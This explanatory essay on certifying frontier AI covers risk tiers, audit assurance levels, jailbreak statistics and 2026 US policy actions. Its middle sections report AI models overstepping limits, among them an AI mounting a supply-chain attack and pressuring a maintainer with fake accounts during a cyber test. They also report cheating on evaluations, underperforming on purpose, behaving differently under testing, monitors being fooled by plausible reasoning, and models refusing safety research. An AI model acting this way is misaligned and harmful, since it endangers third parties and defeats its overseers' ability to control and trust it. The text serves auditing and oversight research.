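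Public access includes the cyber safeguards but no vetting of users, which leaves more risk. Safeguards don't count when a model's weights are released, because users can remove them. A government might accept the developer's own tests at tier 1, require independent ones at tiers 2 and 3, and refuse permission at tier 5.

The rule rewards developers for working on the worst risk. Cyber risk sets the tier for general access, so one more verified step of cyber protection would lower it to tier 2, while better biology filters would not lower it.

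### Where the rule goes wrong

Setting the tier by the highest rating leaves out the other risks, even though the harms add up. For general access, the expected harm is 10³ + 10² + 10², or 1,200 units, but the tier reflects only the 1,000 from cyber attacks. If all three risks were rated 3, the total would be 3,000, or three times what the tier reflects. With three risks, the rule can't understate the total by more than that, and a factor of three is less than half a step on this scale.

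This error becomes more serious if one risk makes another worse. OpenAI's framework warns that a model that has strong cyber skills and can work alone for long periods might get around the systems that confine and monitor it. The company could then lose the ability to track all the other risks. In the example, the monitor earned one step of credit for loss of control, but a model with a cyber rating of 5 might be able to disable it. Assessors should not give credit for a safeguard that the model could defeat.

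Credit for safeguards can cause much larger errors. On a scale where each step is a factor of ten, a safeguard has to prevent 90% of the harm to earn one step and 99% to earn two. If refusal rates equaled the share of harm prevented, Astra's 91.5% would earn about one step and GPT-5.6 Sol's 59% less than half a step.

Even a safeguard that normally prevents 99% of the harm may fail completely for a while, perhaps because someone publishes a jailbreak that works on every request. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the cyber safeguards for general access will fail in this way, with all the harm that the model could do without them. The expected harm from cyber attacks is then:

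0.95 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 100,000 = 5,950

That is almost six times what tier 3 implies. Even a 1% chance of complete failure would roughly double the expected harm. To justify two steps of credit, an assessor would therefore need to believe the chance was well below 1%, and a few weeks of testing seems unlikely to support that.

Cloud ratings avoid this problem because agencies apply the high-water mark before they count any protections. If a breach of a system could get someone killed, the system stays High however well the agency encrypts it. An AI regulator could not simply copy this, because Fable and Mythos would then get the same rating again. But it could publish the ratings before and after safeguards, so that the permission for general access read "5, reduced to 3." If the safeguards failed, everyone would know how dangerous the model was without them. The regulator could also limit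 how far safeguards lower the rating, depending on the evidence that they work. A developer's own tests might lower it by one step at most, and by a second only after independent attackers had tried and failed to get past the safeguards.

### Ratings from data and ratings from tests

The benefits agency official who found the hidden addresses only had to read the files and think about what could happen if they leaked. Reading a model's weights doesn't reveal its abilities in the same way. OpenAI at first said only that Astra might reach the Critical level, and it needed more tests to be sure. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

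A model's rating can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Someone might connect it to a new tool or find a better way to prompt it, and it could then do things the original testers never saw. A cloud system's rating usually changes because the agency puts different data in it, and the agency is in a good position to notice.

Testers are more likely to miss an ability than to find one that isn't there, so rating errors will tend to make models look safer than they are. A regulator should therefore put a model in the higher tier when the results are unclear. OpenAI has a similar rule for models that may be underperforming on purpose. If its testers can't overcome the problem, they use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. Caution can also block legitimate uses, though. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI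 acknowledged the limits on Astra would also stop some government agencies and businesses from using it to fix their own security flaws.

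## What an audit of a frontier model can verify at each level

Four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade audits of frontier developers by how much confidence they can support. An auditor who spends a year inside a company learns much more than one who sends questions to its model for three weeks. Deeper audits can show fairly well whether the company follows its own rules and protects its model's weights, and cloud assessors already check similar things. Deeper audits are less helpful for establishing whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or whether its safeguards will hold, because much of that uncertainty would remain even if the company disclosed everything.

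### The four AI Assurance Levels

The levels come from a research paper that accompanied the January 2026 launch of AVERI, a nonprofit institute set up by OpenAI's former policy chief, Miles Brundage, to promote independent audits. Fortune (2026) compared Level 1 with the outside testing that AI companies already arrange. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says the institute plans pilot audits but isn't trying to become the auditor.

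| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | Three weeks of tests found no sign of a particular dangerous ability |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some view of the model's internal workings, plus test logs, incident records and staff interviews | That the samples are typical and the company isn't deceiving anyone | The company's tests give the results it reported, and it followed its release rules for this model |
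| AAL-3, high | Several years; the weights, the training data and any decision the auditor wants to examine | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has done no secret training above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | That nobody has a method of evasion unknown to the best-equipped inspectors | The company kept to its limits even if it was trying to cheat |

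Suppose a developer says that every copy of its new model running inside the company is watched by a monitor that can stop it. At AAL-1, the auditor receives that statement in writing. At AAL-2, the auditor asks engineers about it and compares their answers with a sample of records of what the company's computers were doing. At AAL-3, the auditor has an automated feed from those computers and can ask about any of them. At AAL-4, the hardware would produce records that the company couldn't secretly alter, and inspectors could arrive without warning.

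The scale's designers recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced, which might mean companies that had come within three months of the state of the art during the past year. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable, expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, and judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 not feasible. With heavy investment, they thought, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

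They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. These are loose estimates, but those for AAL-1 and AAL-2 are within the range that cloud providers reported spending on FedRAMP approval.

An audit's level, like a FedRAMP class, does not show whether the findings were good, so a regulator who required a certain level would still have to decide what result was acceptable.

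A cloud certification covers one service, whereas an AAL audit is supposed to move toward a judgment about the whole company. If an audit covered only a public chat service, its report could be favorable even if the company also had a partner version with weaker filters or an internal research model with none. AAL-1 still has this limitation because it examines one system. The designers also wrote the scale for models whose weights stay private, so it helps least with models whose weights have been released.

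### Whether the developer follows its own rules

Suppose a developer's policy bars anyone outside the company from using a new model until testers have finished trying to jailbreak it and a named executive has approved the results. An auditor can check compliance in much the same way that a cloud assessor checks the rule about departing administrators' accounts. The test logs show when testing ended, the access records show when the first partner connected, and the approval is dated. If the partner connected on March 3 and testing ended on March 9, the company broke its rule.

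An AAL-1 auditor would read the policy and interview a few key people but would mostly accept the company's account of the release. At AAL-2, the auditor would also read the decision records and the log of concerns that staff raised with managers, and would ask people in several departments how they make such decisions in practice. The auditor would rerun some of the company's tests to see whether the results matched. The auditor could also compare outputs statistically to confirm that customers were getting the model the auditor had examined, since a company might otherwise submit a cautious version and sell another.

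Vague rules limit what this kind of audit can prove. An auditor can confirm that OpenAI's leaders met, saw the test results and decided that a model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the company's framework contains no standard for judging whether that decision was wrong. A company can also make its rules easier to follow by weakening them. A government that wanted to base deployment permissions on such an audit would need to write some requirements of its own.

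The auditor also has to find out about models that the company hasn't mentioned. One method is compute accounting, which compares the computing power a company has with what its records explain. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 AI chips. Over 30 days they provide 72 million chip-hours, and the logs account for 69 million. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour, the missing 3 million hours could hide:

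3,000,000 × 1.44 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is less than half of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the auditor could rule out a secret training run as large as the threshold during the month, if the company had declared all its chips and kept honest logs. But the gap would be more than enough to retrain an existing model without its safeguards, and small gaps that recur each month could add up to a large run. AAL-3 requires records that are harder to fake, and the methods for producing them at this scale are still under development.

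### Whether the weights are protected

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the US research organization RAND, defines five security levels for protecting weights and identifies 38 distinct ways to attack them. Like the EU's levels for cloud services, RAND's depend on the kind of attacker they are meant to stop. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker describes Level 1 as enough to stop amateurs, Level 3 as a defense against criminal syndicates or insiders, and Level 5 as protection against a state that has made the weights a priority target.

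RAND's scale measures how strong the protection is, and the AALs measure how sure an auditor can be about it. A regulator would need both. One developer might claim Level 4 security based on its own documents, while another has Level 3 security that an AAL-2 auditor has tested. The first may be safer, but the regulator has better grounds for trusting the second developer's claim.

The auditor first lists every copy of the weights. The FAR.AI speaker says some copies are still on researchers' own machines, including laptops, but expects companies to increasingly keep them in data centers. For each copy, the auditor finds out who can read it and how quickly data can leave the system. A one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days to leave through a connection limited to one megabyte per second, giving the company's security staff time to notice. Penetration testers can then try to get the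 file out faster.

Most of this is ordinary security work, and some frontier developers already have SOC 2 reports from conventional auditors. Those auditors have less experience with threats specific to AI, such as somebody secretly altering a model during training. The SOC 2 reports, like OpenAI's FedRAMP certificate, may also leave out research systems that hold copies of the weights.

Audits provide less confidence at the higher security levels because testers can't fully imitate the attackers. A good penetration testing firm can behave much like a criminal gang, but it lacks a foreign intelligence agency's undisclosed software flaws and ability to recruit an employee, so the agency might steal the weights even if the firm can't. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, defines Level 5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable states when they make the theft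 a top priority. The qualifier "plausibly" is appropriate because nobody can test a system against such an attack. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level, so a permission tier that required it immediately might have no members.

Weights are files that an auditor can locate, but the methods and know-how that make AI systems better are harder to audit, since an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies a similar five-level scale to this knowledge and identifies 44 ways to steal it. Even if a developer's weights were certified as secure, a rival might still be able to build a similar model from what the developer's former employees remembered.

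### Whether the model lacks a dangerous ability

A tester can prove that a model has an ability by getting it to succeed once. No number of failures proves the opposite, because another method might have worked. A test result is therefore a lower bound:

measured ability ≤ ability with the best possible methods

The difference can be large even if the tester and the attacker use the same method. Suppose a model completes a difficult hacking task in one attempt out of 50, on average. A tester who makes 10 attempts has an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, and would probably report that the model can't do the task. An attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 98% chance of success.

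Standard tests cap how much computing an AI agent may use on a task. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in 2026 that raising these caps changed agents' measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. Better tools, better instructions and further training can also bring out abilities that a quick test misses. A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

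Tests can also overstate what a model can do. The institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, so even the lower bound may be too high unless testers read what the model did before they accept a success as real.

When careful testers find no problem, they report that result in narrow terms. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They reported "no confirmed instances," which does not rule out unconfirmed instances or sabotage outside those tests. Two Claude models also often refused to engage with some of the research, and when a model refuses a task, testers cannot see how it would have done the work.

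To give the strongest available evidence that a model can't carry out a particular attack, the developer lists the steps the attack requires and shows that the model fails at one that nobody can skip. Testers use a version retrained not to refuse, with good tools and more computing power than an attacker is likely to buy. They also try easier versions of the step. If the model fails all of those, it is probably well short of completing the real step, and a small improvement in method is less likely to make it succeed.

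An auditor can check most parts of such an argument, including whether the retraining was a serious attempt. At AAL-2, the auditor can repeat the company's tests and look for signs that the model performed below its ability. But the auditor still has to judge whether the developer listed every route to the attack, and a biologist or hacker outside the team may know another one. The argument also stops working as models improve and gain the ability in question. OpenAI could not have made it for GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills, and the case for deploying a model with such abilities depends on its safeguards.

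### Whether the safeguards hold

Testers usually measure a safeguard by sending harmful requests and counting how many get through. Suppose that they send *n* independent requests and the model refuses them all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula that applies to an assessor's sample of account records. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only one time in 20:

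(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If testers send *n* independent requests and see no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers therefore need about 30,000 requests without a failure.

| Requests, all refused | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Harmful answers per million attempts at that rate |
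|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the testers would need roughly 47,000 requests to support the same claim. At 1,000 requests a day, even 30,000 would take a month. As of January 2026, outside testers rarely had more than a few weeks, and some had very low request limits.

The formula also assumes that the requests are independent. If testers write 100 requests and have a program rephrase each one 300 times, they get 30,000 requests but may learn little more than they would from the original 100, because a filter that catches one version will often catch the rest. In the worst case, the real upper bound is 3/100, or 3%, which is 300 times what the testers would report.

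Deliberate attackers cause a more serious problem because they search for requests that work, and each refusal may help them write the next attempt. A weakness might affect one request in a billion and never appear in a random test, yet an attacker who understands the filter could find it in an afternoon. The relevant failure rate is then the one for that attacker's requests, which could be close to 100%, and anyone who reads about the trick can use it too.

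Even attackers who learn nothing from failed attempts can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once about 10% of the time, and 10,000 attempts about 63% of the time. Account monitoring can greatly reduce this risk. If the developer closed an account after 20 suspicious requests, the chance of success per account would be 0.2%, though the attacker could open more accounts.

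A certificate would be more informative if it stated how much skilled effort the safeguards had withstood. The same mathematics gives a rough estimate of the time needed to find a jailbreak. If testers of a certain skill find jailbreaks at a steady average rate, and find none in *H* hours, then at 95% confidence they would need at least *H*/3 hours per jailbreak on average. After 3,000 hours without success, that is 1,000 hours. This may discourage a lone amateur, but 100 equally skilled people could put in 1,000 hours over a weekend. The estimate also fails if somebody invents a better method. In February 2026, UK AISI described an automated attack that worked against the best-defended systems.

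An auditor needs one kind of access to test the filters and another to test whether the company notices suspicious customers. Testers attacking the filters need high request limits and accounts that the company won't close. To test the monitoring, they have to sign up like any other customer. This second test breaks most companies' terms of use, so the auditor needs permission that the monitoring staff don't know about.

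If a model's weights are released, testers also have to try retraining it. In October 2026, UK AISI examined open protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. It found that removing the material was effective, but that the effect might not last through further training.

### When a model's answers don't match its actions

Some safeguards are supposed to limit the model's own conduct, such as training it to stay within its assigned task. UK AISI got unexpected evidence about these in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests cyber skills under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters off. According to a passage the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the institute found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment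 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network but instead tried a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people use. It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. During the attack, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no harm resulted.

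*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the model, starting from the moment before it submitted the code. On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access produced the replies. Separately, they asked the model whether attacking would harm a real person and whether the rules allowed it.

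After an average of about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but it still attacked. Even with all 16 edits, it attacked in every observed run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

The researchers tested seven models this way, and six frequently attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would hurt real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, this gap between answers and actions appeared clearly in just three models. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The researchers think this may be partly because its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it was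 too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results.

These figures show why an auditor should not accept a model's answers as evidence of how it will act. An auditor who only questioned Mythos 5 would have found that it understood the rules quite well. Cloud assessors likewise find that a company's written policy can disagree with its account records. The figures don't estimate how often the models would attack somebody in ordinary use, because all the runs started from one unusual incident with cyber filters off, and a developer would normally put limits on a task in its instructions rather than in a summary.

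An audit of a monitoring system should also include bad actions that come with plausible explanations, because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept a bad excuse. In the study's runs where a model attacked, it explicitly considered the possible harm in only 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic analyzed a separate incident of its own and found that its monitor would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did, because the model's bad reasoning would have made it seem justified.

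The researchers recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's output describes the situation as simulated. A clean result deserves less weight when there are signs that the model may have detected the test, so an auditor should report those signs alongside the score.

### Would higher levels only add paperwork?

A skeptic could accept the whole AAL scale and still argue that the top levels would require more documentation without certifying any more safety. Some existing guidance supports this argument. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, tells auditors of model providers to determine whether technical audits such as red teaming "are formalized and documented." A company could pass that check with well-organized records of very weak tests. Inspectors have repeatedly criticized financial auditors for following checklists mechanically, even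 though those auditors have much deeper access than most AI testers.

One reply is that deeper access lets an auditor examine events instead of descriptions of them. In 2026, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, to investigate four incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet during cyber tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. The agreement gives METR broad access, including to records from outside the period of the incidents, so it can look for cases that the company missed. This goes beyond reviewing paperwork, but Anthropic agreed to it voluntarily and had already disclosed the incidents. A company with something to hide would be a harder test of the approach.

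Continuous monitoring also produces evidence that a written policy can't. If a filter stopped working for six hours one night, an automated feed could show it, but a yearly document review might miss it. The auditor still has to decide in advance what to measure and can't set alerts for unanticipated kinds of attack.

Another answer is to require a safety case, the structured argument that Google DeepMind's staff already review before some releases. A developer might claim that its model won't help an amateur build a weapon because filters stop dangerous requests, account checks catch repeated attempts, and staff can close a new loophole within a day. An auditor can test each part. If staff take a week to close a loophole, the argument fails, even if the other two parts are well documented. A persuasive argument can still be wrong, so the reviewers should include people whose job is to find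 its flaws.

Moving from AAL-2 to AAL-4 mostly reduces the chance that a company is hiding something. Even at AAL-3, the scale's designers expect some doubt to remain about unknown weaknesses in the best methods for making models behave. An AAL-4 audit could prove beyond reasonable doubt that a company ran a test honestly, even if the test was inadequate. To make a higher tier safer as well as better documented, a regulator would also have to require harder tests, such as more hours of attack by more capable people, or a wider margin between what the model can do and what would be dangerous.

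### How many auditors there are

In January 2026, probably only a few hundred people worked full time on independent safety assessments of frontier AI. UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which specializes in testing models for deception, had 15 to 20. Conventional security auditors are much easier to find, so the shortage of safety assessors would mainly affect the verification of claims about abilities and safeguards.

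Few of their projects had gone beyond testing a model. The AAL designers count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. METR saw an unredacted version of a related safety document and could say publicly whether the company's redactions were reasonable. OpenAI also asked outsiders to criticize its risk assessment before it released the weights of its gpt-oss model.

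Outside testers did more in 2026. UK AISI published cyber evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and worked with its US counterpart, CAISI, to assess the Chinese model Kimi K3. UK AISI also tested the internal monitors of frontier AI companies by attacking them. These projects examined particular risks in depth, as METR's new investigation does for particular incidents. AAL-2 would combine months of interviews, internal records and repeated company tests into a judgment about a developer's practices, which none of this work does.

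Demand for auditors is about to grow. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that Illinois became the first US state to require third-party audits of AI models when its governor signed a law on July 6. Large accounting and security firms could fairly quickly supply staff for interviews, record checks and penetration tests. They would struggle more to find people who can tell whether a model is close to designing a pathogen, because many of these experts already work for the companies that need auditing or own shares in them. If a government required AAL-2 audits for every frontier model at once, it would probably get many reports on whether companies had followed their procedures and far fewer serious attempts to break the safeguards.

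## Who may allow, limit or stop a release

Even when a cloud service is certified, an agency official must still authorize the agency to use it. Any duty to buy certified services comes from a separate rule, such as the French decree on sensitive state data. A government could create a similar certificate for frontier models, but it would also have to appoint someone to authorize their use.

### Who could take the agency's place

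The benefits agency's official has the evidence, the power to refuse and a stake in the result. When a company releases a frontier model to the public, no one has all three. The developer has most of the evidence and can hold the model back, but the public would bear most of the harm. A government can act on the public's behalf, but it usually knows less than the developer and needs a law before it can block the release.

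Business customers can still do part of the official's job. A hospital can read an auditor's report and decide whether to give an agent access to its patients' records. That decision protects the hospital's own patients, but it doesn't stop another customer from using the same model for ransomware.

In 2026, Anthropic, the White House and the Commerce Department each decided who could use a frontier model. Members of Congress also proposed a law that would limit how the government makes such decisions.

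### Project Glasswing

Anthropic itself decided in April not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally because it judged the model too dangerous. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes the resulting arrangement, Project Glasswing, as a test by a few dozen trusted cybersecurity vendors, large technology companies and the US government. The model reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades, so it was sensible to limit the release at first to companies that could fix such flaws.

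A developer can set up a program like this quickly, and it knows its own model better than any regulator does. But a security team that Anthropic left out had no regulator to appeal to, and no law would have stopped a competitor from releasing a similar model to everyone. The developer also has a commercial interest in who gets access, since a company admitted early may become a paying customer.

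### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model." A developer whose model crosses the threshold can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. Those partners then have a head start in protecting critical infrastructure, such as power and banking systems.

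According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May allowed 90 days for the review, but some industry officials wanted 14.

Formally, a developer can decline to take part. The order says it does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." The legal website Just Security argues that the administration would have needed a statute, existing or new, to create such a requirement lawfully.

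Outsiders can't easily tell how the review works in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. It was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models it covers. Developers therefore have no public standard to work from when preparing for the review.

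### The June suspension

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used other means to stop a release. Anthropic had given officials a preview of its new model and worked with them to reduce the risks, then released Fable 5 to the public. Reports that users could get around its safeguards followed within days. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the government apparently acted on a report from Amazon.

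| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shuts them off worldwide |
| June 26 | The department lets Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls on both models |

The department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and gave it 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no way to restrict the model to US citizens, so everyone lost access. HSF Kramer calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

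Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, yet it came back first. This makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who was using the models, since vetting users can make up for weaker filters. For four days, the government in effect ran a scheme with a tier for vetted users and none for the public, but it had published no test that Anthropic could pass to move from vetted to public release.

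The legal basis was also doubtful. US export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. But Fable's users receive answers, not the weights. A Harvard Law Review blog essay points out that those answers don't exist until somebody asks for them, and that the department has said potential access is not a release. The department could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items instead, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

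Anthropic chose to negotiate instead of suing. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, did sue, alleging that losing access had significantly affected its business. The right to sue may be of limited use to a developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next release.

On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only as a preview for a small group of partners, and said it did so at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

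The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress both concluded that the United States in effect had a licensing system. The two groups rarely agree on regulation, which makes the conclusion more persuasive, and OpenAI's statement supports it. But OpenAI complied, so its case doesn't show what the government would have done if the company had refused. *What Should Be Done* also accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Its main objection is that no president should be able to decide alone which models companies may release.

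### The FRONTIER Act's three categories of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would replace some of this improvisation with law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and five original cosponsors from both parties proposed it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

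The bill had not become law by early December 2026. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in late August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models and have a committee consider the bill in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

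The Act sorts developers into three categories. The financial tests cover the previous 36 months, and a developer must meet both to move up.

| Category | Threshold | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
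| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an outside auditor check compliance every year; register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Have a licensed organization assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

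A start-up with a powerful model but almost no sales would therefore be in the lowest category and would not need an audit. Under the Act, officials could raise the thresholds as technology changes but could not lower them. If better methods let somebody train a dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

Registration resembles a license in that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without it. To register, the developer only has to give its name, addresses, owners and contacts, and pay a fee. Officials don't assess the safety of its models before they accept the registration.

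### Licensed assessors who cannot refuse a release

Independent verification organizations (IVOs), licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would assess very large developers. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it would keep its methods up to date, and how it would get developers to correct problems. The Under Secretary could grant a license only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. An IVO would lose its license if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected and it had not pointed this out.

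An IVO would judge whether a developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, whereas the yearly auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework. The IVO would report at least every six months and would also cover the developer's internal use of its models.

The Act defines "good enough" as safeguards that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO would therefore have to do much more than a cloud assessor, who might report that a backup failed but leaves an agency official to decide whether the service is still worth using and to answer for the consequences. The IVO, a private organization, would itself have to weigh benefits such as faster drug research against risks to the public such as a small chance of a pandemic.

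But the IVO could not enforce its judgment. If it recommended changes, the developer would have 14 days to say in writing what it had done or intended to do. The IVO would then have seven days to say whether that was adequate. Later regulations could make some corrections compulsory, but under the Act itself a developer could release its next model despite a bad report. If the release broke the developer's own framework, the attorney general could seek an injunction and penalties of up to $1 million a day. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

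A good report would not give a developer any extra permissions either. A FedRAMP certificate helps a provider get work that it could not otherwise get, but a developer with an excellent IVO report could release the same models to the same people as one with a mediocre report. The excellent report would improve the developer's reputation and reduce the risk of an emergency order.

The assessments could also take a long time to start. Suppose Congress passed the Act on March 1, 2027. The rules for licensing IVOs would be due by late August. If the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO with room for clients on December 1, existing very large developers would have until December 1, 2028 to hire an IVO. But the limits on state laws would have no such delay. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise for the bill from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, AVERI asks that federal law not override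 state rules until the replacements are ready.

Those limits would also affect a tiered certification scheme for AI. A state could not require certification for catastrophic risk as a condition of releasing a model. It could still set rules for the AI that its own agencies buy, so it could create its own version of FedRAMP.

### Emergency orders

The closest thing to a refusal in the Act is an emergency order, with which the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to contribute to the incident by helping with a weapon, committing a cyber attack or serious crime without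 meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

An order could apply to particular users, purposes or ways of accessing the model. It could also depend on whether a stated safeguard was in place. For example, if a new jailbreak defeated a model's cyber filter, the secretary could bar unvetted customers from using the model as an agent without restricting the chat service, and could let the restriction end when the developer repaired the filter. The order would have to state what would end it and describe any correction that would remove the danger.

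The secretary would first issue a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If there was no time for that, the secretary would have to explain why in writing. The developer could then ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final order at most 90, although the secretary could renew a final order after a new finding.

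The June suspension would have fitted within these limits. If the secretary had issued a provisional order on June 12 and Anthropic had asked for a hearing the same day, a decision would have been due by July 12, twelve days after the actual suspension ended. Until then, a court could have reviewed the order only on constitutional grounds, because the Act allows ordinary court review only after a final order. Even after a final order, a judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, not because the judge would have weighed the danger differently.

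The Act would give developers a strong protection they lacked in June. Emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could try to avoid this rule by giving another reason, such as ordinary trade policy. The developer would then have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

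### What Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more regulation to block unsafe public releases of powerful models in an open letter published in June. Anthropic later circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

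Anthropic's leaked bill and the FRONTIER Act both put the burden of proof on the government, but at different times. Under the Act, the secretary can stop a model first and defend the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's bill, the government would have to persuade a judge before it could block a model, so a slow court would leave the model on the market. Because a judge would make the first decision, the developer would not need to appeal to get an independent one. This would protect a company from a repeat of June, but it would also protect a company whose model was already helping someone attack a power grid. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress.

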